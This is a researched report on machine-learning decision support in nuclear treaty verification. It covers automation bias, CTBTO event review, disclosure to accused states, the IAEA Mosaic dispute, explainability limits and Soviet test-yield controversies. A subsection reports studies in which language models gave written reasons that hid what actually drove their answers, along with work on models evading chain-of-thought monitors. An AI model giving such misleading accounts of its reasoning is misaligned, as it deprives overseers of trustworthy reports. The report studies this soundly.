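*Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, by Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, describes a version closer to an inspector's work. Participants searched photographs for hyperboloid cooling towers, the wide kind with a narrower middle that many nuclear plants have, among smokestacks, windmills and plumes of steam. The simulated software was right 80 percent of the time.

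Wrong output from the software led the online workers to make more mistakes than they made with no software. A small group of nuclear fuel cycle experts from Sandia did no worse with wrong output than with none, and they benefited when the output was right. Sandia's final report, *Assessing Cognitive Impacts of Errors from Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models*, adds that novices relied on the software more than experts did for the most difficult images.

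This is encouraging, since most treaty analysts are experts. But the experiment had so few participants that a modest effect could easily have gone undetected. Gastelum and colleagues also expect that inspectors will sometimes have to judge unfamiliar equipment and may then behave like novices. An undeclared site is a likely place for that to happen.

The researchers recommend setting the software to produce more false alarms and fewer misses, because people correct false alarms more easily. This was plainly true in their tasks, where a box showed the analyst where to look and anyone who knew what a cooling tower looks like could see whether the box contained one.

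Analysts don't have this shortcut when software labels a seismic recording "explosion". They see only a trace of ground motion, shaped partly by the rock the waves passed through. To check the label, they have to compare P-waves with S-waves, look at recordings from other stations, and know how earthquakes and quarry blasts from that area normally look. This can take more time than the software saved. An anomaly score is even harder to check, because it doesn't show analysts what to look for.

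So the advice to accept more false alarms suits a camera in a reactor hall better than a classifier of distant explosions. Another Sandia paper, *The Cognitive Effects of Machine Learning Aid in Domain-Specific and Domain-General Tasks*, found that simulated help affected people differently in a safeguards task than in a general search task. It recommends testing each system in the setting where it will be used.

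### Cadets and the public

Horowitz and Kahn ran a much larger experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was their own country's or an enemy's. They then got a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which they could follow or ignore. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. In about a tenth of the rounds, participants got no advice.

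People changed their answer 23 percent of the time. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so that figure includes people who sensibly corrected a wrong answer on good advice, and it doesn't measure automation bias. Many participants also had little reason to trust their own judgment, since in the practice rounds they identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, when guessing would give 2.5.

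Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI in one index. People at the bottom of the index changed their answers on AI advice an estimated 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent for people with some background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. The researchers interpret this as overconfidence among beginners.

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point took the same test. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 members of the original public sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

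| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (share of easier rounds with AI advice) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Counted as rejecting right AI advice (same rounds) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives switching rates of 6.5 and 11.6 percent without explaining the difference. Either way, cadets switched a little over half as often.)

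About half the advice was wrong, so the third row means that cadets followed wrong advice roughly 8 percent of the times they got it, and the public 18 percent. The numbers don't really support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that aversion was far more common than automation bias. The last row, in which both groups seem to turn down good advice very often, appears to include rounds where cadets kept a first answer that the AI had just confirmed, which isn't aversion. The comparison covers 516 cadet rounds, and the cadets should have had only about 524 easier rounds with any AI advice at all (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4 of 9 conditions).

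The cadets' lower rate of automation bias looks more solid, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI explain it. But the cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft, took the test three years later and came from one selective institution. The gap remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and AI background. In the same analysis, AI background by itself had no detectable effect, which is some evidence against the idea that teaching people about AI helped.

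Treaty analysts who review alarms for an inspectorate know their subject, have more than ten seconds to decide and can ask a colleague. They also care more about the answer than online workers who earned two dollars for the whole session. In these respects, the experiments probably exaggerate the problem.

In other respects, these experiments may understate how much analysts defer to the machine. Sixty percent of Sandia's pictures contained a T, whereas an analyst may spend a career without seeing a real violation, and people are bad at spotting things they almost never see. The aircraft experiment by Kahn and colleagues measured only whether people followed bad advice, not whether they failed to act when no advice came. Its measure of automation bias also left out the harder rounds, in which the image hid one of the three identifying features, so nobody could check the advice by eye. An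 alarm about a foreign site that inspectors can't visit is more like those rounds.

### A bulletin that analysts correct every day

Analysts at the CTBTO, the test ban treaty organisation, have reviewed machine output for decades. The organisation's main software, a rule-based program called Global Association, works out which signals at different stations came from the same event. It issues draft lists of events one, four and six hours after the signals arrive, according to *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA*, by Ali, Qorbani and colleagues. Analysts then go through the last draft, adjusting arrival times, adding signals the software left out, deleting false events and searching the recordings for missing ones. The events with enough good recordings go into the Reviewed Event Bulletin. In *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes*, Ali and Alamneh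 count 815,005 events in the bulletin from 2000 to 2024, about 89 a day.

In the dataset mentioned earlier, these analysts rejected more than half of the events in the draft. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* describes one of the clues they use. The software builds an event only from the stations that picked up a signal, but an analyst also considers whether the other stations should have picked it up. If a sensitive station close to the supposed event recorded nothing, the event is probably false.

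The automatic list also misses events. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, reports that about 60 percent of the events in the reviewed bulletin start from that list, and analysts find the rest in different ways, including searches from scratch. Ali and Alamneh attribute about 17 percent of the bulletin to scanning, a deliberate search for missed events, most of them below magnitude 4. The two figures were probably counted differently, but together they suggest that the software missed between a sixth and two fifths of the events that analysts published.

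One comparison with outside data suggests that the analysts' corrections are good. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) checked the organisation's events against a dense catalogue from regional networks in the United States. Only 51 percent of the events on the automatic list were real, compared with nearly all of those on the list analysts had reviewed. But the reviewed list contained only 9 percent of the events in the regional catalogue. Many of the missing events were too faint for analysts to notice in the global network's recordings, and the network was not designed to detect every small tremor. Still, as in Sandia's pictures, people were much better at removing false events than at finding missed ones.

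Other methods also find events missing from the reviewed bulletin. Kitov, for example, searches for signals that closely match the recording of an earlier event nearby. In trials, analysts confirmed enough extra events to enlarge the bulletin by 50 to 70 percent. Kitov has since applied the method to the days around the alleged Chinese test of June 2020.

### What NET-VISA added

NET-VISA is the organisation's machine-learning alternative to Global Association. It learns from past bulletins how long waves take to reach each station, how often each station detects an event of a given size, and how often a station reports a signal that no event caused. It then searches for the set of events that best explains the signals. It scores each proposed event by comparing the probability of the observations if the event happened with their probability if it didn't. The score is close to the likelihood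 ratio that an accuser needs, but it also takes account of where earthquakes usually occur.

That last feature worried people, since a secret test might well take place where earthquakes are rare. In a trial on data from 2013, the program gave North Korea's nuclear test of that year a score of 821.5, and the unusual location had lowered that score by only 12.7. The signals from a large explosion easily outweighed the prior. A faint explosion with few signals would have a smaller margin.

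In the year to July 2019, NET-VISA's automatic list contained 86 percent of the events in the reviewed bulletin, compared with 70 percent for Global Association's. It was hardly better on false events. About 53 percent of its entries had no match in the bulletin, against 56 percent for the older software. (Some of these were real events that too few stations had recorded.)

The organisation has been cautious about the change. Since January 2018 analysts have reviewed the older software's list first and then used NET-VISA to look for anything missing. Ali and colleagues found that analysts saved 4.6 percent more events after this started, or about seven more a day. They compared periods of 1,200 days before and after the start, so something else may have contributed to the increase. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025)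 reports that by September 2025 the organisation was adding NET-VISA events to the standard lists. It was also preparing to train the program on five to ten years of data to make its results more consistent.

In an early trial, NET-VISA proposed 116 further events in three days of data that analysts had already reviewed. The analysts accepted 42 as real events they had missed and rejected the other 74, nearly two thirds of the total.

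Deference is less of a problem here than in the laboratory. The analysts have the original recordings and written rules for what counts as an event, and they do not have to say whether an event was a nuclear test. They also handle dozens of events a day and often see the software make mistakes, which keeps them from trusting it too much. Reviewers of a system that raised one alarm a year about a suspected weapons site would not get this practice.

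### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Warning people about software errors does little to help them catch those errors. In a study by Matzen and colleagues, people told to watch for one particular kind of error caught no more of that kind. A general warning about errors helped somewhat. So did telling people that the pictures without a T were the most important, which made them search the unmarked pictures harder. With the 70-percent software, this raised the share they found of the Ts the software had missed from 28 to 51 percent. Explaining how the software reached its result doesn't reliably help either. Matzen and colleagues cite studies in which explanations made people trust a model more than they should.

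#### Judging before seeing the output

Everyone in the aircraft experiments answered before getting any advice, and some still switched from a right answer to a wrong one, so judging first doesn't eliminate automation bias. The experiments can't show whether it reduces the bias, because they had no comparison group that saw the advice first. Judging first also leaves a useful record of the analyst's initial verdict. If an analyst called a site ordinary and then changed the verdict after seeing a score of 0.99, outsiders can see how much of the conclusion came from the machine.

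The analyst usually gets a case because the software flagged it, and knows that. An inspectorate could hide which site was flagged by mixing it with, say, 19 unflagged ones and asking the analyst to judge all 20. This would be too slow for every alarm but practical for the few that might lead to an accusation.

#### Independent second teams

The case for a second team rests mainly on arithmetic. In the earlier example, 11 false alarms survived a careful review. If a second team also rejects 89 percent of false alarms, and its mistakes are independent of the first team's, only about one survives and the probability that a remaining alarm is real rises from 46 to 89 percent. If the second team repeats half of the first team's mistakes, the probability rises only to 63 percent. None of these experiments measured how often two real teams make the same mistake. They probably do so often if both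 look at the same image and know what the software and the first team concluded. Giving the second team different data therefore helps more than staffing it with different people.

#### Planted test cases

An inspectorate can add cases with known answers to the analysts' work, much as airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. There is indirect evidence that this keeps people alert. A research review cited by Kahn and colleagues found more automation bias with software that was consistently accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. In one Sandia experiment with software that was 90 percent accurate, people caught 89 percent of false alarms when false alarms made up two thirds of the software's errors, but only 50 percent when they made up one third.

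Planted cases are the only remedy here that also measures the reviewers' performance. By the rule of three, an analyst who rejects all 30 planted false alarms may still accept up to 10 percent of false alarms in the long run. The planted cases have to look real, and somebody has to withdraw them before they reach a minister, because an invented alarm about a real country could do damage.

#### Training

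The evidence is strongest for expertise in the subject, though it comes from the cooling-tower study, which had a small expert group. The evidence for general instruction about AI is weaker. If the curve Horowitz and Kahn found reflects how people change as they learn, a short introductory course might make them trust AI more. But they compared different people at one moment and didn't follow anyone through a course. Practice on real cases with quick feedback seems more promising, but it is hard to provide. The analysts who judged the Syrian building, for example, had to wait until after the government fell for confirmation.

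### When a superior wants a particular answer

Nobody in these experiments had a boss who wanted a particular result. Kahn and colleagues note that an organisation can order its staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, and that the resulting mistakes wouldn't be due to automation bias in the operator. Training the operator wouldn't fix them.

A ministry can put pressure on a review without ordering a result. Suppose it accepts every "suspicious" verdict but sends every "innocent" one to a second reviewer, which seems merely thorough. If each reviewer wrongly accepts 11 percent of false alarms, the first accepts 11 out of 100 false alarms, and the second accepts about ten of the remaining 89. The number of false alarms accepted rises from 11 to 21, and the probability that an accepted alarm is real falls from 46 to 31 percent, even though every reviewer was honest and careful.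 Sending the "suspicious" verdicts to a second reviewer instead would have removed almost all the false alarms.

Officials can also lower the threshold until the software flags the country they have in mind, or choose which experts to rely on, as US intelligence did when it gave too little weight to government centrifuge specialists' doubts about Iraq's aluminium tubes. But a government may have reason to prefer an "inconclusive" result if it is negotiating with the suspected state or fears what an ally will do with the finding.

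A human reviewer is therefore a weaker safeguard inside an accusing government than at the CTBTO, where the analysts' employer has no stake in whether a tremor was caused by a bomb. It would help if the government set the threshold and the rules for a second review before it knew which country they would affect, and kept every analyst's first answer on file, including dissenting ones.

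## What can an accused state demand to see?

A file of analysts' first answers helps only people inside the accusing government. The accused state sees the charge and perhaps a picture. To contest a machine-learning finding, it can demand the raw data, the method and its error rates, the reasons for this particular output, or a chance to rerun the analysis. Each demand addresses a different doubt. The table uses the example of a classifier that has labelled a building in a satellite image as a secret reactor.

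| What the state demands | Doubt it can settle | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The raw data | Whether the image is genuine and shows the right place on the right date | Whether the classifier interpreted it correctly |
| The method and its error rates | How often the classifier mistakes innocent buildings for reactors | Whether this building is one of the mistakes |
| The reasons for this output | What in the image the classifier reacted to | Whether something innocent could look the same |
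| A chance to rerun the analysis | Whether the accuser reported the output honestly | Whether the output is true |

An innocent state usually gains most from seeing the raw data, because it knows the site. If the pipe in the image drains a laundry, the state's officials can say so and invite someone to inspect it. The third demand depends on explainability, the degree to which a person can state and check the reasons for a system's output.

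A rerun has limited value because a classifier can repeat the same mistake. But it can expose an accuser who tried 20 settings and published the only one that gave the label "reactor". It also matters for language models, whose answers can change from one run to the next.

### Older disputes over the same demands

States made these demands long before anyone offered a machine-learning finding as evidence. The disputes over the 9M729 missile, the "alleged studies" and the state-level concept were not about trained models.

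The United States accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty, whose ban covered ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, with a cruise missile called the 9M729. Russia complained for years that the United States had offered no proof. The State Department replied that it had privately given Russian officials the names of the companies that built the missile and the coordinates of the tests. In January 2019 Russian officers showed foreign military attachés a launch canister and said the missile's range was 480 kilometres. The United States did not attend, arguing that nobody can tell how far a missile flies by seeing it on display. Tracking data from the flights could have established the range, but neither government published any.

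Russia's engineers knew how far the missile had flown, so the evidence would have mattered mostly to other countries. NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the charge in December 2018, and their governments had access to some of the intelligence. Governments without that access had to decide whom to trust. A guilty state has as much reason to ask for evidence as an innocent one, if only to learn what the accuser knows, so other governments can infer little about guilt from the request.

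In the dispute over the "alleged studies", Iran wanted to see the original documents. From 2005 other governments gave the IAEA documents describing Iranian work on explosives, uranium conversion and a missile warhead. Under a work plan of August 2007, the agency was to give Iran access to them. In May 2008 Mohamed ElBaradei reported that the agency held much of the material only in electronic form and had no permission to give Iran copies. Iran called the documents forgeries and pointed out that anyone can alter an electronic file. ElBaradei urged the governments that had supplied the documents to let the agency share them.

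Without originals, the agency relied on corroboration. In November 2011 it judged the information credible overall, because material from more than ten states was consistent and matched the inspectors' own findings. In December 2015 it concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort towards a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003. Corroboration is a reasonable substitute for an original if the sources are independent, but Iran could not check whether they were.

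The third dispute was about the state-level concept, the IAEA's method of assessing a country as a whole instead of applying the same checklist to every facility of a given type. Its analysts decide where to look using all the relevant information they have, including what other governments provide. From 2012 Russia objected that this would make safeguards subjective and let rival states' intelligence steer inspections, and countries including Iran, Argentina and Brazil raised related concerns. The agency's staff explained the concept in a 2013 report and, when this didn't satisfy the critics, in a longer supplementary document in 2014. The IAEA still refers to both documents.

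Supporters replied that the agency's Statute invites members to supply useful information, and that inspectors in Iraq would have missed the secret facilities there if they had ignored such information. Both points are sound, but a state still can't learn from them how analysts weigh a rival's tip against its own declaration. If a trained model did the weighing, this would be harder to determine.

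### What disclosure gives away

Accusers usually reply that disclosure exposes their sources and teaches cheats how to hide. In August 2019 President Trump posted a photograph of a failed Iranian rocket launch, and amateur satellite watchers soon worked out which American spy satellite had taken it. In 1995 the US ambassador confronted Indian officials with satellite evidence that India was preparing a nuclear test. India held off, but in 1998 it hid its preparations so well that US intelligence missed them. Many accounts attribute this partly to what India had learned in 1995.

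Letting an accused state query a trained classifier freely is risky, because the state can adjust a disguise until the classifier no longer flags it. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked a commercial image classifier without seeing its inner workings. They sent it pictures of handwritten digits, trained a substitute model on the labels it returned, and used the substitute to design small changes to other pictures. The classifier mislabeled 84 percent of the altered pictures.

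Secrecy is a strong reason to refuse unlimited reruns and to avoid publishing images from spy satellites. It is a much weaker reason to withhold commercial satellite images, which anybody can buy, or samples that inspectors take on the ground. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives an inspected state the right to keep part of every sample or take a duplicate, so its own laboratories can repeat the analysis.

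The accused mainly needs the false-positive rate, and the accuser can disclose it without revealing which violations the system misses, which would help a cheat. Suppose an accuser discloses a false-positive rate of 1 percent and adds only that sensitivity is at least 74 percent. The likelihood ratio is then at least 74, compared with 95 in the earlier example. Other governments can work out roughly how strongly the alarm supports the accusation, while a cheat learns almost nothing about which violations would go undetected.

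An accuser may have honest reasons for withholding some of its evidence, but other governments can't tell those reasons from dishonest ones. They are entitled to give less weight to evidence they can't examine.

### Did software produce the finding against Iran?

The closest thing to a public dispute over a machine-learning finding concerns Mosaic, the IAEA's safeguards software. Critics claimed that Mosaic had produced the Board's June 2025 finding against Iran.

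According to the IAEA (2018), Mosaic (Modernization of Safeguards Information Technology) was a three-year, €41 million project in which 150 in-house professionals developed more than 20 applications. Much of it is office software that inspectors use to plan and report their work, and it replaced hundreds of thousands of paper documents. *The Use of New Analytical Capabilities Established Under MOSAIC*, a symposium paper, covers tools for better reporting and for monitoring the safeguards department's performance. Mosaic also raised the number of open-source items the agency collects from tens of thousands a year to 140 million.

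The analytical part is more relevant to the charge. Bloomberg's *Peter Thiel in Eye of Iran Storm as Deadline Looms for Trump* (2018), which drew on IAEA documents and officials who knew the programme, reported that a Palantir tool adapted from predictive-policing software was at Mosaic's "analytical core". The tool turned databases into maps of the ties between people, places and nuclear material. It also helped inspectors plan and justify unscheduled inspections, 60 of which had taken place in Iran since 2016. The IAEA's own *IT Upgrades Strengthen Nuclear Safeguards Worldwide* mentions analytics and visualisation tools that "support the drawing of safeguards conclusions".

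Mosaic does more than store records, and Palantir supplied only part of it. But neither the agency's descriptions nor Bloomberg's report mentions a component for deciding whether a state has cheated.

The claim that it did so in 2025 comes from opponents of the war and critics of Palantir. One early version appears in *The key nuclear allegation that started the war* (2025), a commentary by Alastair Crooke, a former British diplomat. The Ron Paul Institute republished it from the Strategic Culture Foundation, an outlet that the US Treasury sanctioned in 2021 as an arm of Russian foreign intelligence. Crooke relied on another partisan outlet, DD Geopolitics, for the claim that Mosaic's data had shaped the agency's May 31 report by flagging anomalies at two Iranian sites. The passage he quotes cites no document and gives the wrong date for the Board's vote. It also seems to misreport Bloomberg's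 figure of 60 unscheduled inspections as more than 60 suspect sites.

Byline Times' *Palantir’s Double Conflict of Interest in the War Against Iran* (2026), an investigation hostile to Palantir, says that Mosaic flagged a surge of enriched uranium between June 6 and 12. It names no source for this, and a surge in June can't have influenced a report dated May 31. In PassBlue's *Palantir, Seemingly Everywhere All at Once* (2025), a former IAEA legal officer wrote more cautiously that Palantir had "apparently" played a role in the report.

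The timing of the case also counts against the claim. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, the agency identified its questions about undeclared material in 2018 and 2019. UNifeed's *UN / IAEA GROSSI PRESSER* (2025) records Rafael Grossi telling reporters in October 2025 that the May report contained "nothing fundamentally different" from what the agency had been reporting for many years. Klarenberg, a journalist who regards Mosaic as a spying tool, agrees that the report offered no new evidence and dealt with decades-old activities. If so, it is hard to see what a sudden alarm from the software would have added. The report also did not allege that Iran was racing to build a bomb. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* found clear evidence in it that Iran had violated its safeguards obligations, but no evidence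 of a current illicit programme.

Iran's mission in Vienna sent an 18-page rebuttal on June 3, which appears in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran attacked the report section by section. It objected to documents from Israel, photographs of supposed neutron detectors and a poor satellite image, but never mentioned software, artificial intelligence, Palantir or Mosaic. Iran wanted to discredit the report, so it would probably have argued that the report relied on such tools if it had believed this, although it couldn't see how the agency's analysts worked.

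No public evidence supports the claim that Mosaic produced the finding. Inspectors very probably used it on the Iranian file, because so much of their work passes through it. According to Citizen Portal's summary, Grossi replied that inspectors draw the conclusions. That answers the critics' main claim but doesn't show how far the software's maps influenced which leads inspectors followed. Without exposing any source, the agency could describe what the analytical tools produce and what a person must do before the agency questions a state about a lead.

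Andreas Persbo, who then ran the verification group Vertic, described a better reason to worry in a 2018 interview with Bloomberg. He said that if analysts feed a false assumption into such a system without marking it as doubtful, it returns a false result, and "you'll end up convincing yourself that shadows are real". Iran made a similar complaint in its rebuttal about the evidence that went into the report, and an explanation of the software would not have answered it.

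### What a technical explanation delivers

Suppose a classifier had flagged one of the Iranian sites and Iran had demanded to know why. Developers have several methods for explaining a classifier's output, but researchers have found serious limits in each.

#### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that influenced the model's score. In one common method, a program calculates, for each pixel, how much the score would change if that pixel were slightly brighter, and highlights the pixels with the largest effect.

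Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing from its training remained. A map that reflects what the network learned should then change completely. Some methods passed this test, but others, including guided backpropagation, produced maps that barely changed. These methods behaved much like an edge detector, which traces the outlines in any picture. A diplomat shown such a map would see the reactor building outlined and might conclude that the classifier had recognised it.

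Even a faithful map of which parts of an image influenced a network's output does not show what the network recognized them as. For example, one network labelled spectrograms as "curtains" even though its output depended on the same stripes an expert would look at.

#### Feature attributions

For trade data, a developer can divide the score among the facts that went into it. SHAP, a popular method, does this with a rule from game theory. Suppose a model scores a shipment at 0.1 when given no unusual facts about it. A lathe in the cargo alone raises the score to 0.3, a supplier that also serves listed buyers alone raises it to 0.2, and both together raise it to 0.9.

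The lathe raises the model's output by 0.2 if it is added first and by 0.7 if it is added second, so its share is the average, 0.45. The supplier raises it by 0.1 if added first and by 0.6 if added second, so its share is 0.35. The two shares add up to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9. The accused state can tell from these shares which facts to contest, but not that the model was reacting mainly to the combination of the two.

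To calculate the shares for a real model, the program feeds it many altered versions of the case, some of which don't resemble any real shipment. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) exploited this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* by building a classifier that judged real defendants by race alone but used a harmless rule for cases it identified as artificial. SHAP and a similar method, LIME, then often attributed its decisions to harmless features. A dishonest accuser could use the same trick to hide that a model relies mainly on the country's name.

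Explanations of a model's output can conflict even when its developers are honest. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues found that popular explanation methods often rank the features differently for the same output, and that practitioners have no principled way to choose between them. An accuser could pick the ranking that looks most incriminating.

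#### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the case that would have changed the model's output, such as "without the pipe to the river, the model would not have flagged the building". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed such explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), partly because a company can provide them without revealing its model. They would suit a treaty dispute because they give the accused state a specific claim to answer.

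However, one output can have many counterfactuals, and a slight change to the input can produce very different ones. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained models on loan and crime data that looked fair to an auditor. After a tiny change to the input, the counterfactuals offered some groups a way to a better decision that was up to 20 times easier. Two nearly identical photographs of the same building could likewise produce different explanations. If a counterfactual is reliable, a guilty state can use it to learn exactly what to hide, such as a pipe that it could bury.

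#### Simple models

A developer can also avoid the need for an explanation by using a model that people can follow. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2019) argues for this. One of its examples uses a few rules about age, sex and previous offences to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, and is about as accurate as a commercial system whose workings are secret. In seismology, a threshold on the ratio of P-waves to S-waves is a comparable model. A foreign scientist with the recordings can repeat the calculation, which satisfies the third and fourth demands.

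Seeing how a model works doesn't necessarily help people catch its errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices in New York with a model's help. Those who saw a simple model's workings could predict its output better. But seeing the workings made people worse at noticing when the model made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This problem matters less for an accused state, because its experts have weeks to look for mistakes and a strong incentive to find them.

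#### A language model's written reasons

A language model can write an assessment that reads like an analyst's, with a reason for each step, but those reasons may not be what caused the verdict. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models sample multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and their accuracy dropped by as much as 36 percent. Their written explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons for the wrong answers.

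Newer models that reason at length before answering had the same fault. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Both models date from early 2025, and later ones may do better or worse.

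In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had got 95, the model instead described the school method of carrying the one. The tracing method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

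A model's written reasoning is more informative when the model can't do the task without it. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) found that models had difficulty hiding their intentions when a task was hard enough that they had to write out intermediate steps. This is a good reason for an inspectorate to keep and read the text, but it doesn't show that the reasoning written for any particular assessment gives the true cause of the model's conclusion.

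An accused state would learn more from a rerun that leaves out the country's name, or the sentence saying that the minister is worried about this site, than from the written reasons. If the verdict changes, the omitted detail influenced it, even if the written reasons don't mention it.

### Checking the object instead of the model

An accuser can often avoid these difficulties by confirming the classifier's finding some other way. If a classifier labels a building a reactor and inspectors then find a reactor inside, nobody needs to know why the classifier was right.

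In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that verification of past treaties relied on physical measurements that trained experts could validate independently, while methods for looking inside neural networks can't yet provide evidence that all experts would accept for treaties limiting military AI. They give an example from the INF Treaty. The banned Soviet SS-20 missile looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. The inspected side could test the detector and dispute the count, so it didn't have to trust an opinion.

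Iran's rebuttal shows how differently a state treats evidence it can check and evidence it can't. Iran did not deny that inspectors had found uranium particles at Turquzabad and Varamin, but blamed sabotage. It called the documents from Israel fabricated. It also complained that the agency had raised the issue of a uranium metal disc without providing any supporting document, and had linked particles at Turquzabad to those at a laboratory without sharing the information behind the match. These were demands for raw data, which better explanations of the reasoning would not have met.

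Follow-up evidence has to be strong to replace trust in the model. In the earlier example, 95 percent certainty required a likelihood ratio of about 19,000. An independent check has to supply only a factor of 200 if other governments accept the alarm's likelihood ratio of 95, but the full 19,000 if they give the alarm no weight. Finding a reactor core could do that, but a second satellite image from the same angle could not. Publishing the model's error rates therefore still helps when the check is good but not decisive.

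Some flagged objects are gone before anyone can check them. The IAEA inferred, partly from a satellite image, that containers removed from Varamin had ended up at Turquzabad. Iran objected that one poor-quality image could not support that conclusion. A heat map over the image would not have added detail, and by then inspectors could no longer open the containers. In such a case, an accuser can limit the charge to what others can check, as the IAEA's Board did with Iran.

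## What happened when seismic evidence was used to allege banned nuclear tests?

An underground explosion shakes the ground far beyond the country that sets it off, so other governments and independent scientists often have their own recordings of an event that leads to an accusation. They have used these recordings to examine American accusations against the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Seismologists and intelligence analysts made the judgements in these disputes, and no published evidence shows that a machine-learning finding started any of them.

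### Soviet tests and the 150-kiloton limit

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974. It limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. Both governments promised to keep to the limit from 1976, although neither had ratified the treaty. In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation", but conceded that the evidence was ambiguous.

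American analysts had no way to measure the yield of a Soviet test, the energy it released, directly. They had its body-wave magnitude, m_b, which describes the size of the P-waves that reach distant stations through the Earth's interior. Magnitude is logarithmic, so an increase of 1 means ground motion ten times as large. Its relation to the yield Y, in kilotons, is

m_b = a + b × log10(Y)

The constants a and b depend on the rock. For the US test site in Nevada, Murphy (1981), in *P Wave Coupling of Underground Explosions in Various Geologic Media*, gave 3.92 and 0.81. Solving for the yield gives

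Y = 10^((m_b − 3.92) / 0.81)

A Nevada test at the 150-kiloton limit would therefore register a magnitude of about 5.7. The largest Soviet tests in eastern Kazakhstan registered about 6.1, which the Nevada formula converts to 491 kilotons, more than three times the limit.

But the upper mantle beneath Nevada is hot and weakens P-waves on their way down, while the old, cold rock beneath eastern Kazakhstan weakens them less, so the same explosion registers a higher magnitude in Kazakhstan. To use the Nevada formula there, an analyst must first subtract a correction from the magnitude. The table shows how different corrections change the estimated yield of a Soviet test of magnitude 6.1.

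| Correction subtracted | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | 491 kilotons |
| 0.2 | 278 kilotons |
| 0.3 | 209 kilotons |
| 0.4 | 158 kilotons |

US analysts had long applied some correction, but they disagreed about its size. Each change of 0.1 magnitude units in the correction changes the estimated yield by about a third, so the disagreement was large enough to make a compliant test look like a serious violation.

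Sykes and Cifuentes (1984), in *Yields of Soviet Underground Nuclear Explosions from Seismic Surface Waves*, avoided this problem by using surface waves, which travel through the outer layers of the Earth and mostly bypass the hot mantle. Yields calculated from these waves confirmed that a large correction was necessary. With that correction, the seven largest Soviet tests had nearly identical yields close to 150 kilotons, as one would expect from a government that was testing up to the limit but not beyond it.

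Random error would have made some of those tests look like violations anyway. Suppose that 95 percent of estimates fall within a factor of two of the true yield. If the Soviet Union had set off 20 explosions of exactly 150 kilotons, about ten of the estimates would have exceeded the limit, and about four would have exceeded 200 kilotons. An accuser who cited only those four could have made legal tests look like violations. In *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, considered all the estimates together and found them consistent with Soviet compliance.

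The treaty's protocol contained a remedy for the dispute over the correction. Each government was to give the other geological data on its test sites and the true yields of two past explosions in each testing area. But the exchange was to happen only on ratification, and the Reagan administration didn't want to ratify the treaty until verification improved. Michael Krepon, in a post collected in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, describes the treaty as stuck in the Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating, so the accusation helped delay the exchange of data that could have been used to test it.

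In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismic stations near the Kazakh test site. The Soviet authorities had the instruments switched off during nuclear tests, but recordings of other events showed how efficiently the local rock carried seismic waves. The same year, the CIA changed its method for estimating the yields of Soviet tests, which lowered its estimates by about a fifth.

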